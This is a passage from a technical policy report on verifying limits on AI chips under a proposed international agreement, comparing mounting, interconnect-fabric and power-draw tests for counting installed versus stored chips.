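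The limit of 16 follows from the draft's rules on training, which require approval for runs above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. That many chips could do a modest amount of training without permission but could not practically reach the banned level. They would also have cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the limit by accident.

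Other proposals set the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds for processing speed from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and from *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Converted at 990 trillion operations for each H100, they compare as follows:

| Threshold | Operations a second | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | 10^17 | 101 |
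| *Keep the Future Human*: licence | 10^18 | 1,010 |
| *A Narrow Path*: ban | 10^19 | 10,100 |
| *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 10^20 | 101,000 |
| US order and proposed rule: report | 10^20 | 101,000 |

The US government would have started asking for reports on a machine at the size where Aguirre would prohibit it. The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest. For a large owner, the choice between the four tests is likely to make a far smaller difference than the choice of threshold.

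### Co-location, bandwidth and joint work

Under the MIRI draft, a covered cluster must be large enough, and its chips must also meet one of three conditions. They must be physically co-located, have links between their separate machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second, or be networked to work together.

The bandwidth condition resembles the cluster-network variant of the fabric test, but its threshold is very low. One 800-gigabit port on a GB300 rack provides 32 times the required bandwidth. The condition that the chips work together depends on how the owner uses them, which would be harder for an inspector to establish.

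For most chips neither condition matters, because co-location is enough. Seventeen H100s in crates in the same room form a covered cluster, although nobody has mounted, powered or connected them. Co-location therefore covers chips that would fail all four tests. It covers the dark rack in the data hall and would have covered it in the warehouse. Even if each of the rack's 72 chips were only as fast as an H100, together they would reach four and a half times the size limit.

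The draft's examples of clusters that meet the definition include an earlier 72-chip rack (the GB200 NVL72) and three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". Two such servers would hold 16 H100s and fall just outside the definition, which requires more than 16. The draft sets no maximum distance for co-location, so it is unclear whether chips in two buildings on one campus count together.

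The draft's opening phrase, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", is also loose. Read literally, it could combine all the chips a company owns worldwide into one set. The three conditions would then have no purpose, because they make sense only if the definition excludes small, separate groups.

Under this rule, whether a chip is covered depends on how many other chips are with it. If an owner adds one H100 to a room that holds 16, the number of covered chips jumps from 0 to 17, while the room's computing power rises by only a sixteenth. This hardly matters for an owner with 100,000 chips in a few halls, but it would distort the count for a university or a small company. It also gives owners a reason to keep groups just below the limit. The draft forbids owners from splitting a cluster to avoid the definition or rotating small stocks between sites.

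The draft uses the word "installed" in its article on chip production. International monitors would track every new chip until its owner had installed it in a declared cluster, but the draft does not define what installing requires. The omission is harmless here because the chip stays under observation as responsibility passes from the people tracking deliveries to the people monitoring the site. It would matter if installed and stored chips had different limits, because which limit applied would then depend on the missing definition.

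### Powered off and still counted

Under Article VII of the draft, if the agreement's technical body decides it cannot reliably verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. The chips must then stay off, with continuous verification by inspectors or another approved method.

Chips still count when they are switched off. They still belong to a covered cluster, the owner must still list them in the register, and moving them still requires notice and approval. The idle centrifuges at Fordow had the same status under the Iran deal. This avoids the main weakness of the power test, which is that an owner can reduce its total by turning off a hall.

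However, continuous verification is expensive. Scher and colleagues expect that current chips would need either permanent on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology is available. If an agreement used the power test to decide which chips were installed, every chip that an owner claimed was in storage would need continuous verification, because a single inspection shows only that a rack was off that day. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors need continuous verification only for chips whose use they cannot verify in another way.

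The technical body may also restrict the bandwidth between chips so that they can run existing AI models but cannot train large new ones, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. An owner could therefore have a hall of chips that are mounted, powered and serving customers around the clock but deliberately poorly connected. All of them count towards the total, but the strict fabric test would misleadingly class them as stored if the restriction kept them out of an interconnect domain.

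### Small groups and the memory limit

The definition's minimum size makes the rules harder to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) pointed out that someone could spread a large training run over many small, separate groups of chips, each below the threshold. The draft already banned this, since chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But if inspectors found one small group, its owner could deny any connection with the others, and the group on its own would be legal.

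Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Developers have usually regarded slower links as impractical for training large models. Experiments will have to show how far that still holds, but the drafters' institute now doubts it enough to change the text.

A second limit, on memory, was added to fix this. A group of chips is now covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to the chips, the total for 16 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The new limit is stricter for chips that have more memory relative to their speed than the H100. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep 16 outside a monitored facility under the old wording but only nine under the new one.

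MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. More sites mean more purchases and more technicians who might inform the authorities. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, but both figures are rough because they come from MIRI's own simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI also published them before the full report was available.

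A rule that counted every mounted chip, wherever it stood, would have no minimum group size and so would avoid this gap. But it would cover more chips than inspectors could check, because small sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think groups of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about groups of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

The memory limit also complicates counting chips in H100-equivalents. Ten H200s equal about ten H100s by speed but more than 17 by memory. This does not matter when deciding only whether a group of chips needs monitoring, but for a national limit expressed in H100-equivalents, the parties would have to choose one measure to apply to every chip.

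### Counting every chip from manufacture

The MIRI draft leaves only small groups of chips out of its count. A simpler agreement could count every chip from the factory to its certified destruction and set one limit on the total, without having to determine whether any chip is installed. Baker, and separately Koopmanschap and Barten, describe much of what this would require. Their methods would work without a separate installed category, though neither work argues against having one.

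Baker takes the accounting of nuclear material as a model. States declare how much they have and where it is, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Uranium in storage counts the same as uranium in a reactor. For chips, Baker outlines ways to detect three kinds of cheating: getting chips to undeclared places, hosting them there, and tampering with chips at known sites. An inspector could look for all three without deciding which chips were in use.

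The nuclear record supports this approach for declared stocks but shows that it can reveal little about undeclared material. Baker found that in about 50 years of full IAEA safeguards, no state had attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility. But standard inspections missed secret facilities built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Counting everything also requires boundaries. Negotiators compromised on where in the supply chain the nuclear accounts would begin. The standard agreements did not cover uranium mines and mills, and they allowed exemptions for small quantities. Later protocols gave the IAEA more information about the mines and mills and about the exempted material. Negotiators of a chip agreement would have similar arguments about whether a chip exists when its silicon leaves the fabrication plant, when a packaging plant adds the memory, or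 when it passes its final test. But these questions are easier to settle than whether a rack is installed, because each chip goes through those stages once and in order.

Very few companies can make chips, which gives chips one clear advantage over uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a controlled facility. They think this is feasible because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need and only three companies make the chips' fast memory. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a few sites.

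Existing chips are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and governments with legal powers could locate far more chips. Even so, a limit on possession would start with a large number of chips that nobody outside the companies that owned them could locate.

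The strongest reason to count possession alone, as the MIRI draft does, is that owners can't lower their total by unplugging a rack, removing a tray or blocking a signal. Inspectors also don't have to interpret cables and breakers. A party can't quickly exceed the limit by installing chips from an uncounted stockpile, because every chip it has already counts against a single limit. To stop reserves from growing, the MIRI draft would let its governing council cap annual production at a level that allows replacements and modest expansion.

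### The case for two limits

It is hard to choose a single limit that suits both installed and stored chips. If the parties in the earlier example replaced the limits of 100,000 installed chips and 50,000 stored with one limit of 150,000, each could run all 150,000 from the first day, 50% more than before. If they set the limit at 100,000, spares and deliveries would use up part of the allowance, and an owner with 150,000 chips would have to sell or destroy a third of them.

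Replacing 50,000 destroyed chips would cost roughly $1.6 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Governments may find it easier to agree that companies should put chips into monitored storage than to agree that they should destroy them, especially if the governments expect the agreement to end or the limits to rise. New START similarly allowed for non-deployed launchers.

Two limits can also provide warning. Under a single limit, every chip a party owns may already be running, so the party could start prohibited work without any visible change. If 50,000 chips are in storage, the party must move or connect them before using them, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. The length of the warning, like breakout time, depends on whether the stored chips are loose parts or finished racks.

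An agreement with separate limits on installed and stored chips still requires nearly everything that possession counting does. Parties can calculate the stored total only by subtracting installed chips from all known chips, and a chip missing from the register is counted in neither group. It therefore makes sense to build the full register first and divide it afterwards. If the parties then failed to agree on what "installed" means, they would still have a total they could limit.

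## What hardware documents say about mounting and interconnection

To sort the chips in a register into installed and stored, the parties need an event they can date and check. Manufacturers' manuals describe in detail the events behind two of the tests, mounting and fabric. Mounting is a physical step that happens at different points in production for different products. Joining a fabric domain is mostly a software procedure, which runs again after every restart and may already have run in the factory.

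### Cards, boards and trays

The simplest accelerators are cards that fit an expansion slot, like the graphics card in a desktop computer. NVIDIA sells the L40S and one version of the H100 this way. A technician opens the server, presses the card into the slot and attaches a power cable. One person can mount or remove a card in minutes.

Larger servers carry eight accelerators on one baseboard, together with the switch chips that connect them. The H100 board has four switch chips and the B200 and B300 boards have two, according to NVIDIA (2019), a guide the company has since extended to newer products. Workers fasten each accelerator module to the baseboard under a large heat sink, then put the baseboard into the server. Because mounting has two steps, any dispute over whether a finished board counts as installed would involve eight accelerators at once.

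A GB200 or GB300 compute tray holds two boards. The manufacturer permanently attaches two accelerators to each board, next to a general-purpose processor, so a repair crew has to remove at least two accelerators at a time.

| Design | Step that mounts the chip | Chips that change together | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot card | Pressing the card into a server | 1 | Pulling out the card |
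| Eight-chip baseboard | Fitting the baseboard in a server | 8 | Removing the baseboard |
| GB200 or GB300 tray | Fitting the board in a tray, at the factory | 2 | Opening the tray and removing the board |

A GB200 tray is itself a server, so chips in trays on a pallet count as installed under the mounting test unless the rule also requires the trays to be in a data hall.

The list of devices that a server's software makes at startup is an unreliable count of its accelerators, because an administrator can exclude an accelerator by adding its identifier to a configuration file and restarting. NVIDIA describes this procedure for chips that keep failing. The chip stays on the board, but ordinary status queries no longer show it and programs cannot use it. An inspector who knew about the feature could list the excluded chips with a separate command, but it would still be safer to define mounting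 by what is physically in the server.

Software records can also list chips that have been removed. In an NVL72 rack, the control software lists chips by slot, using a 64-bit identifier that each chip receives during manufacture. It also reads the rack's serial number from a small memory chip on the cable assembly at the back. An inspector could compare these records with a treaty register. However, when a technician removes a tray and leaves the slot empty, the software still lists the tray's four chips in their old positions, according to NVIDIA's (2025) guide to dividing these racks. It marks them as having no NVLink connection but still rates the group they belonged to as healthy.

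### Which tests a chip passes before delivery

Chips in the two main hardware designs can first pass the same test at different assembly stages, which are L10 (server), L11 (rack) and L12 (group of racks). This is because an eight-chip server has its own switch chips, while a GB200 tray depends on switches elsewhere in the rack.

| Stage | Mounted in a server? | In an interconnect domain? |
|---|---|---|
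| Loaded board on a shelf | No | No |
| L10, eight-chip server under test | Yes | Yes, while it runs |
| L10, single GB200 tray under test | Yes | No |
| L11, complete NVL72 rack under test | Yes | Yes, while it runs |
| L12, group of racks under test | Yes | Yes, and on a cluster network too |
| Rack in a lorry or warehouse | Yes | No |

An NVL72 rack typically leaves the factory as a complete cabinet at L11, or after L12 if the buyer has also ordered tests on several racks together. Some manufacturers instead ship L10 trays to another company, which builds the racks. In that case, one firm mounts the chips and another, perhaps in a different country, connects them into a domain for the first time.

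The chips in the dark rack very likely joined a domain during factory testing, since makers check the NVLink connections before shipping. A fabric test that counts any chip that *has joined* a domain would then count the dark rack as installed, along with almost every other finished rack. To avoid this, the rule would have to require that the chip be in a domain now, or that it has joined one at its declared site.

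### How a chip registers with the fabric

In an NVL72 rack, one of the switch trays runs the control software, which includes a program called Fabric Manager. When the rack starts, registration goes roughly as follows:

1. The links between the accelerators and the switches become active.
2. Fabric Manager finds the switches and accelerators in the rack.
3. The driver, the software on each compute tray that operates its accelerators, sends Fabric Manager a request called a probe.
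4. Fabric Manager assigns each accelerator to a group and supplies the addresses and routes that it needs to reach the others.
5. The driver records the outcome and two identifiers.

Each chip has a cluster identifier, which is the same for every chip in the domain, and a clique identifier, which shows the chip's partition, a group within the domain whose members can exchange data. Scheduling software uses both identifiers to decide which chips should share a job, according to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*.

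NVIDIA's management library, a set of functions for monitoring its chips, reports registration as one of four states. *Fabric definitions* lists the states, and NVIDIA's other manuals explain what they mean in practice.

| State | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Not supported | The chip or its software does not use this procedure |
| Not started | Registration has not begun, for example because the links are down |
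| In progress | The driver has not yet received a usable answer |
| Completed | The procedure has ended, and a separate status shows whether it succeeded |

If some of a chip's links are inactive, its state can be "completed" and its status "insufficient resources", even though it hasn't joined the fabric. A rule based on these readings would therefore have to require both "completed" and "success". A card that doesn't use this kind of fabric can show "not supported" and still run programs normally.

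Technicians can read the state by running a one-line command on a compute tray. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray problems* gives the same command for its version of the GB300 rack, so the readings do not depend on which company built the rack.

### What can run before and after registration

While registration is in progress, the operating system, the driver and the monitoring tools all work, but programs that compute on the accelerators generally do not. *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*, a help page from the cloud company DigitalOcean, covers servers with eight H100s. If Fabric Manager is not running, all eight chips can show "in progress", and any program that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its accelerators, stops with an error. The page first recommends starting Fabric Manager, which took four seconds in its sample log.

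On such a server, registration shows which chips can run a new CUDA job. The fabric test works best here, because the count changes when the usable computing power does. If the owner has not started one required program, none of the eight accelerators can be used, and the test would correctly show this.

Once a job is running, the chips depend less on Fabric Manager, the control software. If it stops on an H100 server, existing jobs continue but new ones fail to start. In persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded between jobs, new jobs can also start until the chips are reset. In an NVL72 rack, Fabric Manager can crash and restart without interrupting data transfers already under way between chips. A count based on whether the control software is running would therefore miss chips that are still in the middle of a training run when it stops.

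The reported state can also be out of date. NVIDIA labels several readings of "completed" and "success" as stale, because they can persist after a switch tray restarts and takes some links down, after a chip has an internal error, or after an administrator removes a chip from its partition. In the last case, the links are still active, but the chip no longer belongs to a group.

An inspector can get around some of this by checking both ends of the connection. The compute tray shows the chip's registration state, and the control software on the switch tray shows which partition, if any, the chip belongs to. If the compute tray shows "completed" but the switch tray shows no partition for the chip, the chip has probably been removed since it registered. Both readings come from the owner's machines, so their value to an outsider depends on who receives and signs them.

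Software bugs can also make a chip's reported status misleading. In its January release notes, NVIDIA (2026) reported fixing a fault that could make a chip appear healthy from the switch side while it was resetting and unable to use NVLink. Another fault, which remained unfixed, sometimes made a chip show "insufficient resources" after a reset although all of its links were active. NVIDIA advised resetting the chip again and, in some configurations, waiting about ten seconds before checking the status. An inspector who took a single reading at the wrong moment could misclassify a working chip.

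### One rack, many partitions

By default, all 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack form one NVLink domain with one partition. An administrator can divide the domain into partitions as small as one accelerator. Cloud companies do this to keep customers' work separate, since accelerators in different partitions cannot exchange data over NVLink. A partition takes a few seconds to set up.

Partitioning changes the clique identifier but not the cluster identifier, because NVIDIA does not treat a partition as a separate domain. An agreement could likewise count every chip in the domain, however the owner had divided it. If it counted only chips that could exchange data with others, an owner could split a rack into single-chip partitions so that none of its 72 chips counted as installed. Each chip could still do work that fits on one accelerator, including running many smaller AI models for customers.

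An owner can also change one setting to stop the default partition from forming. The rack then starts with all its chips powered but unable to communicate over NVLink until an administrator creates a partition. The strict fabric test would classify the rack as stored, although a command could bring it into full use within seconds.

Some operators change partitions many times a day for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes a driver for the Kubernetes scheduling software that can activate a partition when a job needs one and deactivate it afterwards, on eight-chip servers and some other single-machine systems. For GB200 machines, NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes a way for users to reassign chips without knowing how the data centre is laid out. If each reassignment changed a chip's treaty status, a busy cloud company would produce more notices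 than anyone could usefully check.

A domain can also span more than one rack. The GB200 NVL36x2 has 36 accelerators in each of two cabinets, and cables between their switches join them into one 72-chip domain, the same size as that of a single NVL72. An inspector who counted one domain per rack would count two domains instead of one, though the chip count would still be correct.

### Racks with missing parts

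Owners often receive equipment in batches, and parts fail, so many racks will be incomplete on any given day. How much this matters depends on the part.

| Condition | What the chips can still do | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| No cables to other racks | All 72 work as one machine | Run and test 72 cables to the cluster network |
| One switch tray missing | Each chip can work, but none can use NVLink | Insert the tray, restart and recreate partitions |
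| Nine of 18 compute trays missing | The other 36 chips work together normally | Insert and start nine trays |
| One chip's NVLink connection failed | The other 71 work together | Reset the chip, or replace the faulty part |

NVIDIA's design uses InfiniBand for the cluster network that links racks, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. A rack with no cables to other racks can still use all its internal links. Even if each of its 72 chips were only as fast as an H100, an isolated rack running at half its maximum speed on 8-bit numbers would take about 160 days to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The cluster-network variant of the fabric test would class the rack as stored for all of those days.

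The time needed to add the cables depends on the distances and the size of the crew. If a technician takes five minutes to run, plug in and check each cable, a GB300 rack with 72 ports would take six hours. The 50,000 stored chips in the earlier example, in about 700 racks, would take 4,200 hours of work, or about ten and a half working days for a crew of 50. The five minutes is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out setting up the network switches. Still, inspectors who found the cables missing would have days of warning at most.

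**A missing switch tray.** Every accelerator in an NVL72 links to every switch chip, so the rack cannot run normally with eight of its nine switch trays. NVIDIA says that when a switch or its tray fails, all the accelerators lose their NVLink connection and administrators can use them only as standalone chips. An undelivered tray should have the same effect. The chips would still have their cluster-network ports, which run at about a ninth of NVLink's speed. Experiments on slow networks could show how much training the chips can do over those ports.

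This gives owners an easy way to manipulate a strict fabric count. Removing one switch tray would take 72 chips out of the domain. Removing one tray from each of 700 domains would take out about 50,000 chips, and the owner could put the trays back after the inspectors left. NVIDIA's maintenance procedure requires deleting all the partitions in the domain first and recreating them afterwards, but that adds little work.

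The effect of a failed switch also varies between generations of NVIDIA hardware. On eight-chip A100 servers, an administrator can choose a mode that disables the failed switch and runs all the accelerators at five-sixths of their normal bandwidth. On H100 servers, the accelerators fail to complete registration and no new CUDA program can start. On the NVL72, the accelerators can work separately. A rule written for one of these products would give misleading results for the other two.

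A rack can start with some or all of its compute trays missing. Under the default settings, Fabric Manager adds accelerators to the default partition as it finds them, so those in trays added later join without a command. NVIDIA's manuals show sample readings for partitions of 36 and 64 accelerators, both marked healthy.

Nine spare trays beside a half-filled rack are therefore close to being usable. If the power and cooling are already sufficient, a crew only needs to slide in each tray and start it. However, if an administrator has created another partition, the default partition may stop accepting new chips, and those chips cannot run anything until somebody assigns them. Assigning them also takes seconds.

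If an accelerator loses its connection to a switch, the job running on its partition fails, but the administrator can restart it on the remaining chips. A reset of a few seconds clears many faults. A damaged cable assembly takes longer to repair, and the administrator must first delete every partition in the domain, which temporarily leaves all 72 chips without a partition even if only one has a failed link.

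If a cable between the cabinets of a two-cabinet NVL36x2 fails and there is no spare, the number of accelerators that count as installed under the fabric test depends on a setting. By default, the system keeps all 72 accelerators and reduces their bandwidth, so all of them could still count. In a second mode, it excludes enough accelerators to keep the rest at full speed, so somewhat fewer could count. In a third, it marks the whole partition as unhealthy and waits for an administrator, so possibly none would count.

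A sample reading in NVIDIA's fabric management manual shows that the counts from these tests can differ by less than 3% at an ordinary site. The reading covers seven racks, which would hold 504 chips in 126 trays if full. The software found 123 trays with 492 chips, 491 of which had a healthy NVLink connection, and all seven domains appear as healthy. An attribution rule like the one in START would count 504 chips, and the fabric test would count 491. The mounting test would count 492 if the three missing trays were absent, but up to 504 if they were in their slots and switched off. The reading does not show which was the case. This is one example from a manual, and it is weak evidence about a site where the owner is trying to hide something.

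### Google, AMD and chips without NVLink

A general rule cannot rely on NVIDIA's registration states, because other makers do not use them. The ideas behind the states apply to other hardware to varying degrees.

Google links its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), directly to their neighbours in a grid. A TPU v4 rack holds 64 chips, and optical switches can join 64 racks into a machine of 4,096 chips. Google has reported that it could put each rack into service as soon as that rack was ready, whereas with the previous generation it had to wait until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place. Under a fabric rule that required a complete domain, working TPU v4 racks would stay in the stored group until the last one arrived. If the rule required only a working link to another accelerator, each rack would count from its first day.

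TPUs also complicate the mounting test. A TPU v4 tray holds four accelerators, but the CPU that controls them is in a separate machine, connected by cable. Someone could argue that the tray is not a server and that its chips are therefore not mounted. The agreement could rule this out by defining a server as any enclosure that holds accelerators and supplies their power and data connections, wherever the controlling CPU is.

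AMD's MI300X is closer to NVIDIA's eight-chip servers. Eight modules sit on one baseboard, so the mounting test works the same way. But each accelerator links directly to the other seven, so there are no switch chips to remove, and a broken link affects mainly one pair of chips. The fabric test still makes sense, but inspectors would need different evidence for it. AMD has also announced Helios, a 72-accelerator rack that is closer to the NVL72.

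The fabric test does not work for accelerators that have no fast links. The L40S has no NVLink connector, so it can never join a domain of this kind. It has a little over a third of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 L40S cards in running servers would have the computing power of about 37,000 H100s, yet all of them would count as stored under the test. The card version of the H100 is a borderline case. A technician can join two of these cards with a small bridge that clips across the top, so whether they count as installed would depend on that bridge.

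The cluster-network variant would cover the L40S, since servers full of them normally connect to a network. But the variant would then depend on how fast the network has to be, and laws and drafts already disagree on that.

### The two tests against the four criteria

The mounting test is a crude measure of usable computing because it counts in full the chips in an unpowered rack, a rack without a switch tray, or a tray on a pallet. At an established site the error may be only a few percent, as in NVIDIA's seven-rack example. For an owner who receives chips faster than buildings and power become available, the error could be very large.

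The server test does well on the other criteria. An inspector can count trays from the front of a rack without switching anything on, and can open a sample to check that they contain the chips on the register. A chip is either in a server or not, provided the agreement specifies whether loaded boards and trays like Google's count as servers.

How quickly an owner can change the count depends on the product. Taking 50,000 chips out of GB200 trays would mean removing about 25,000 boards. At an assumed half hour per board, that would take 12,500 hours of work, and the owner would then have to reverse the change. Slot cards would take far less time. But if the rule counts only servers in a data hall, the owner of GB200 trays can wheel the racks out without opening the trays.

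The fabric test is better at excluding equipment that nobody can use yet. On an H100 server, it identifies almost exactly the chips that can start a new job. But it also excludes chips that are computing alone, and it excludes the L40S even when it is in heavy use. Checking it requires power, access to the owner's control software and some care with stale readings. Owners can change the result in seconds with a command, or in minutes by pulling one tray, and they may do so innocently whenever a customer's job ends. A chip that is resetting or waiting for an answer has a clear technical state, but the agreement would have to specify which group each state belongs to.

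Most of these faults arise because a chip must stay in a domain continuously to count as installed. The parties could instead count a chip as installed from the first time it joins a domain at its declared site until someone physically removes it from the hall. Restarts, repairs and partitions would then not change its status. Chips without fast links would need another starting event, such as running their first program on site. The dark rack would still count as stored until its first start, so the parties would have to accept a stock of finished racks that need only power, coolant and a few minutes of software setup before use.

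## What experiments show about power draw and slow networks

The power test relies on the assumption that a working chip draws noticeably more electricity than one that is not working, and the fabric test on the assumption that a chip without fast links is of little use. Engineers have tested both assumptions, mostly while trying to save electricity or train models more cheaply. A meter on one server can usually show whether its chips are busy, but a meter on a whole building reveals little about how many chips are inside. Chips on slow networks can run many AI models well, and small experiments suggest they can also train models with modest losses in performance.

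### Power draw from off to full load

The H100 has the most published measurements. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, sampled ten times a second. An idle chip drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its 700-watt rating, and a stress test raised that to 696 watts. A whole idle server drew about 420 watts out of a possible 3,520.

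Loading a program raises an accelerator's idle power draw even if the program does nothing. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports an increase of about 50 watts on an H100 and found that the size of the loaded model made no measurable difference. The increase may explain why *The xPU-athalon* (2026), which compares accelerators from several makers, reports that an idle H100 draws 20% of its rated power, twice the share that Vercellino and colleagues measured. Once the chip starts answering users, its draw depends on how many requests it handles at once, according to measurements cited in *The 1/W Law* (2026).

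| State of an H100 | Draw | Share of rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 0% | |
| Idle, no program loaded | 72.5 W | 10% | Vercellino and colleagues |
| Idle, program loaded | About 50 W more | About 17% | *The Model Parking Tax* |
| Answering one request | 300 W | 43% | *The 1/W Law* |
| Answering 128 requests at once | 600 W | 86% | *The 1/W Law* |
| Stress test | 696 W | 99% | Vercellino and colleagues |

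Training also tends to draw less power than the server's rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined laboratory measurements with public data on eight-chip H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of that. Power draw can vary widely during a job. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image model on 16 of their servers, the total moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, so an inspector's single reading could have been wrong by a factor of four.

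Power draw varies just as much on newer chips. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran several image models on eight-chip servers with NVIDIA's B200 and B300. With each model running as fast as they could make it, the chips drew between 36% and 97% of their rated power. The low figures came from models that split the work into many small operations, which left the chip idle between them. Zand and colleagues suspected immature software but could not confirm it.

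*The xPU-athalon* reports that an idle accelerator from SambaNova, another maker, draws 40% of its rated power, a larger share than a B300 drew in the least demanding of those jobs. A power test to separate idle chips from working ones would therefore need a separate threshold for each model. The strict test avoids this problem because it counts any chip that draws power, including idle ones.

Chips are often idle in ordinary use. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, logged 756 chips at a university every second for 31 days. One L40S drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and 110 watts with one loaded but inactive. In jobs that served live users, chips were inactive for 61% of the time they had a program loaded. In a separate test, a program was kept inactive for 34 minutes and the draw never fell back. Over the month, the fleet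 used 41.6% of the energy implied by its power ratings, so an inspector who divided the energy by the ratings would have counted roughly 310 chips instead of 756.

### From a meter reading to a number of chips

Power accounting compares the electricity that a site should use, given its declared chips and work, with what a meter records. Baker and colleagues describe a related method called compute accounting, which checks whether declared work explains all the computing at a site. They suggest three ways to use power meters and other sensors:

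- Count the hours that chips are active, and compare them with the hours the declared work would take if the owner ran it efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from the power drawn and the energy that each operation needs.
- Compare the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

No simple formula converts power draw into a rate of computation. Chips can run at anything from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic and temperature. Counting active hours is less demanding than estimating computation and closer to what the power test needs.

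Suppose a meter covering only a hall of GB300 racks reads 14.2 megawatts. Each rack holds 72 chips and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts a chip. If every rack is at full load, the hall contains 100 racks and 7,200 chips. The other rows below are rough estimates because they apply the shares measured on H100s to the newer rack.

| State of every rack | Draw per rack | Racks | Chips |
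|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 142 kW | 100 | 7,200 |
| Training, at 76% of the maximum | 108 kW | 132 | 9,500 |
| Idle, at 20% | 28 kW | 500 | 36,000 |
| Idle, at 12% | 17 kW | 833 | 60,000 |

The hall more likely holds a mixture of busy and idle racks. Fifty racks at full load would use half the power, and the other half could supply about 417 idle racks at the lower figure, for a total of 33,600 chips. The hall could also hold any number of racks that are off, since they add nothing to the reading. The rack's maximum power is a little uncertain too. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 135 kilowatts as the designed power of the same rack, which would raise the full-load count to 105.

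A simulation by Vercellino and colleagues gives a similar range. They modelled a 10-megawatt site with about 2,840 of their four-chip servers. With every server busy, the site peaked at about 7.3 megawatts. At the idle draw they measured, the same servers would use about 1.2 megawatts. Power readings for the same 11,360 chips could therefore differ by a factor of about six, even with every chip switched on.

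In the example, the meter reading means that at most 7,200 chips can be at full load at that moment. If only the racks use the supply, at least 100 racks must be present. If the meter also covered cooling and storage, there could be fewer than 100.

Chips are more efficient below their maximum power, so a limit on how many can run at full load does not exactly determine how much computing a site can do. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150-megawatt site that now has about 83,000 GB200 chips. They projected that cutting each chip from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%. Within the same power budget, 86,000 chips at 960 watts would do about 11% more work than 74,000 at 1,200 watts. The chip model matters more. They found that a GB200 does about twice as much work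 per watt as an H100, so an inspector has to know which chips are in the hall to convert megawatts into H100-equivalents.

Power accounting is more useful when the owner has declared what is in the hall. If the declaration lists 100 racks, all training at 76% of their maximum power, the meter should read 10.8 megawatts. A reading of 14.2 megawatts leaves 3.4 unexplained, which is enough for about 32 more racks in training or 200 idle ones.

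Smaller discrepancies could be prediction error. Newkirk and colleagues' model of the power draw of H100 servers in training had an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for estimates based on power ratings. In this hall, an 11.4% error is about 1.2 megawatts, so 11 extra racks in training, or 72 idle ones, could go unnoticed. Better data on the site should reduce the error but would not reveal a rack that is switched off.

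### Where to put the meter and whom to trust

A few standard meters can measure the power draw of a whole data centre, but their readings also include general processors, switches and cooling. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip precisely may require redesigning the server. They suggest instead metering the units that distribute power to servers, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

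Meta's experience shows that power readings from existing equipment need checking. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in each rack consistently overstated the draw, so they calibrated the readings against sensors on the electrical panels upstream. A panel can carry 197.5 kilowatts. Meta budgeted 49.2 kilowatts for a rack of 36 chips, so one panel could supply about four racks, or 144 chips. A meter on the panel would not detect a single missing tray but should show whether a whole rack had started or stopped.

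Meta's power budget also shows how maximum ratings can mislead an inspector. The parts of each 36-chip rack could draw 72.1 kilowatts if they all peaked together, but Meta's engineers judged this very unlikely and budgeted less. An inspector who divided the budgeted power by 72.1 kilowatts would miss about a third of the racks.

Much of the evidence on individual chips comes from software on the owner's machines. Vercellino, Zand and Lei and their colleagues all measured power with NVIDIA's management library. Vercellino and colleagues cite an error of about ±5% for the library. That is accurate enough for research, but an inspector could not assume that an owner under a treaty limit had not altered the software.

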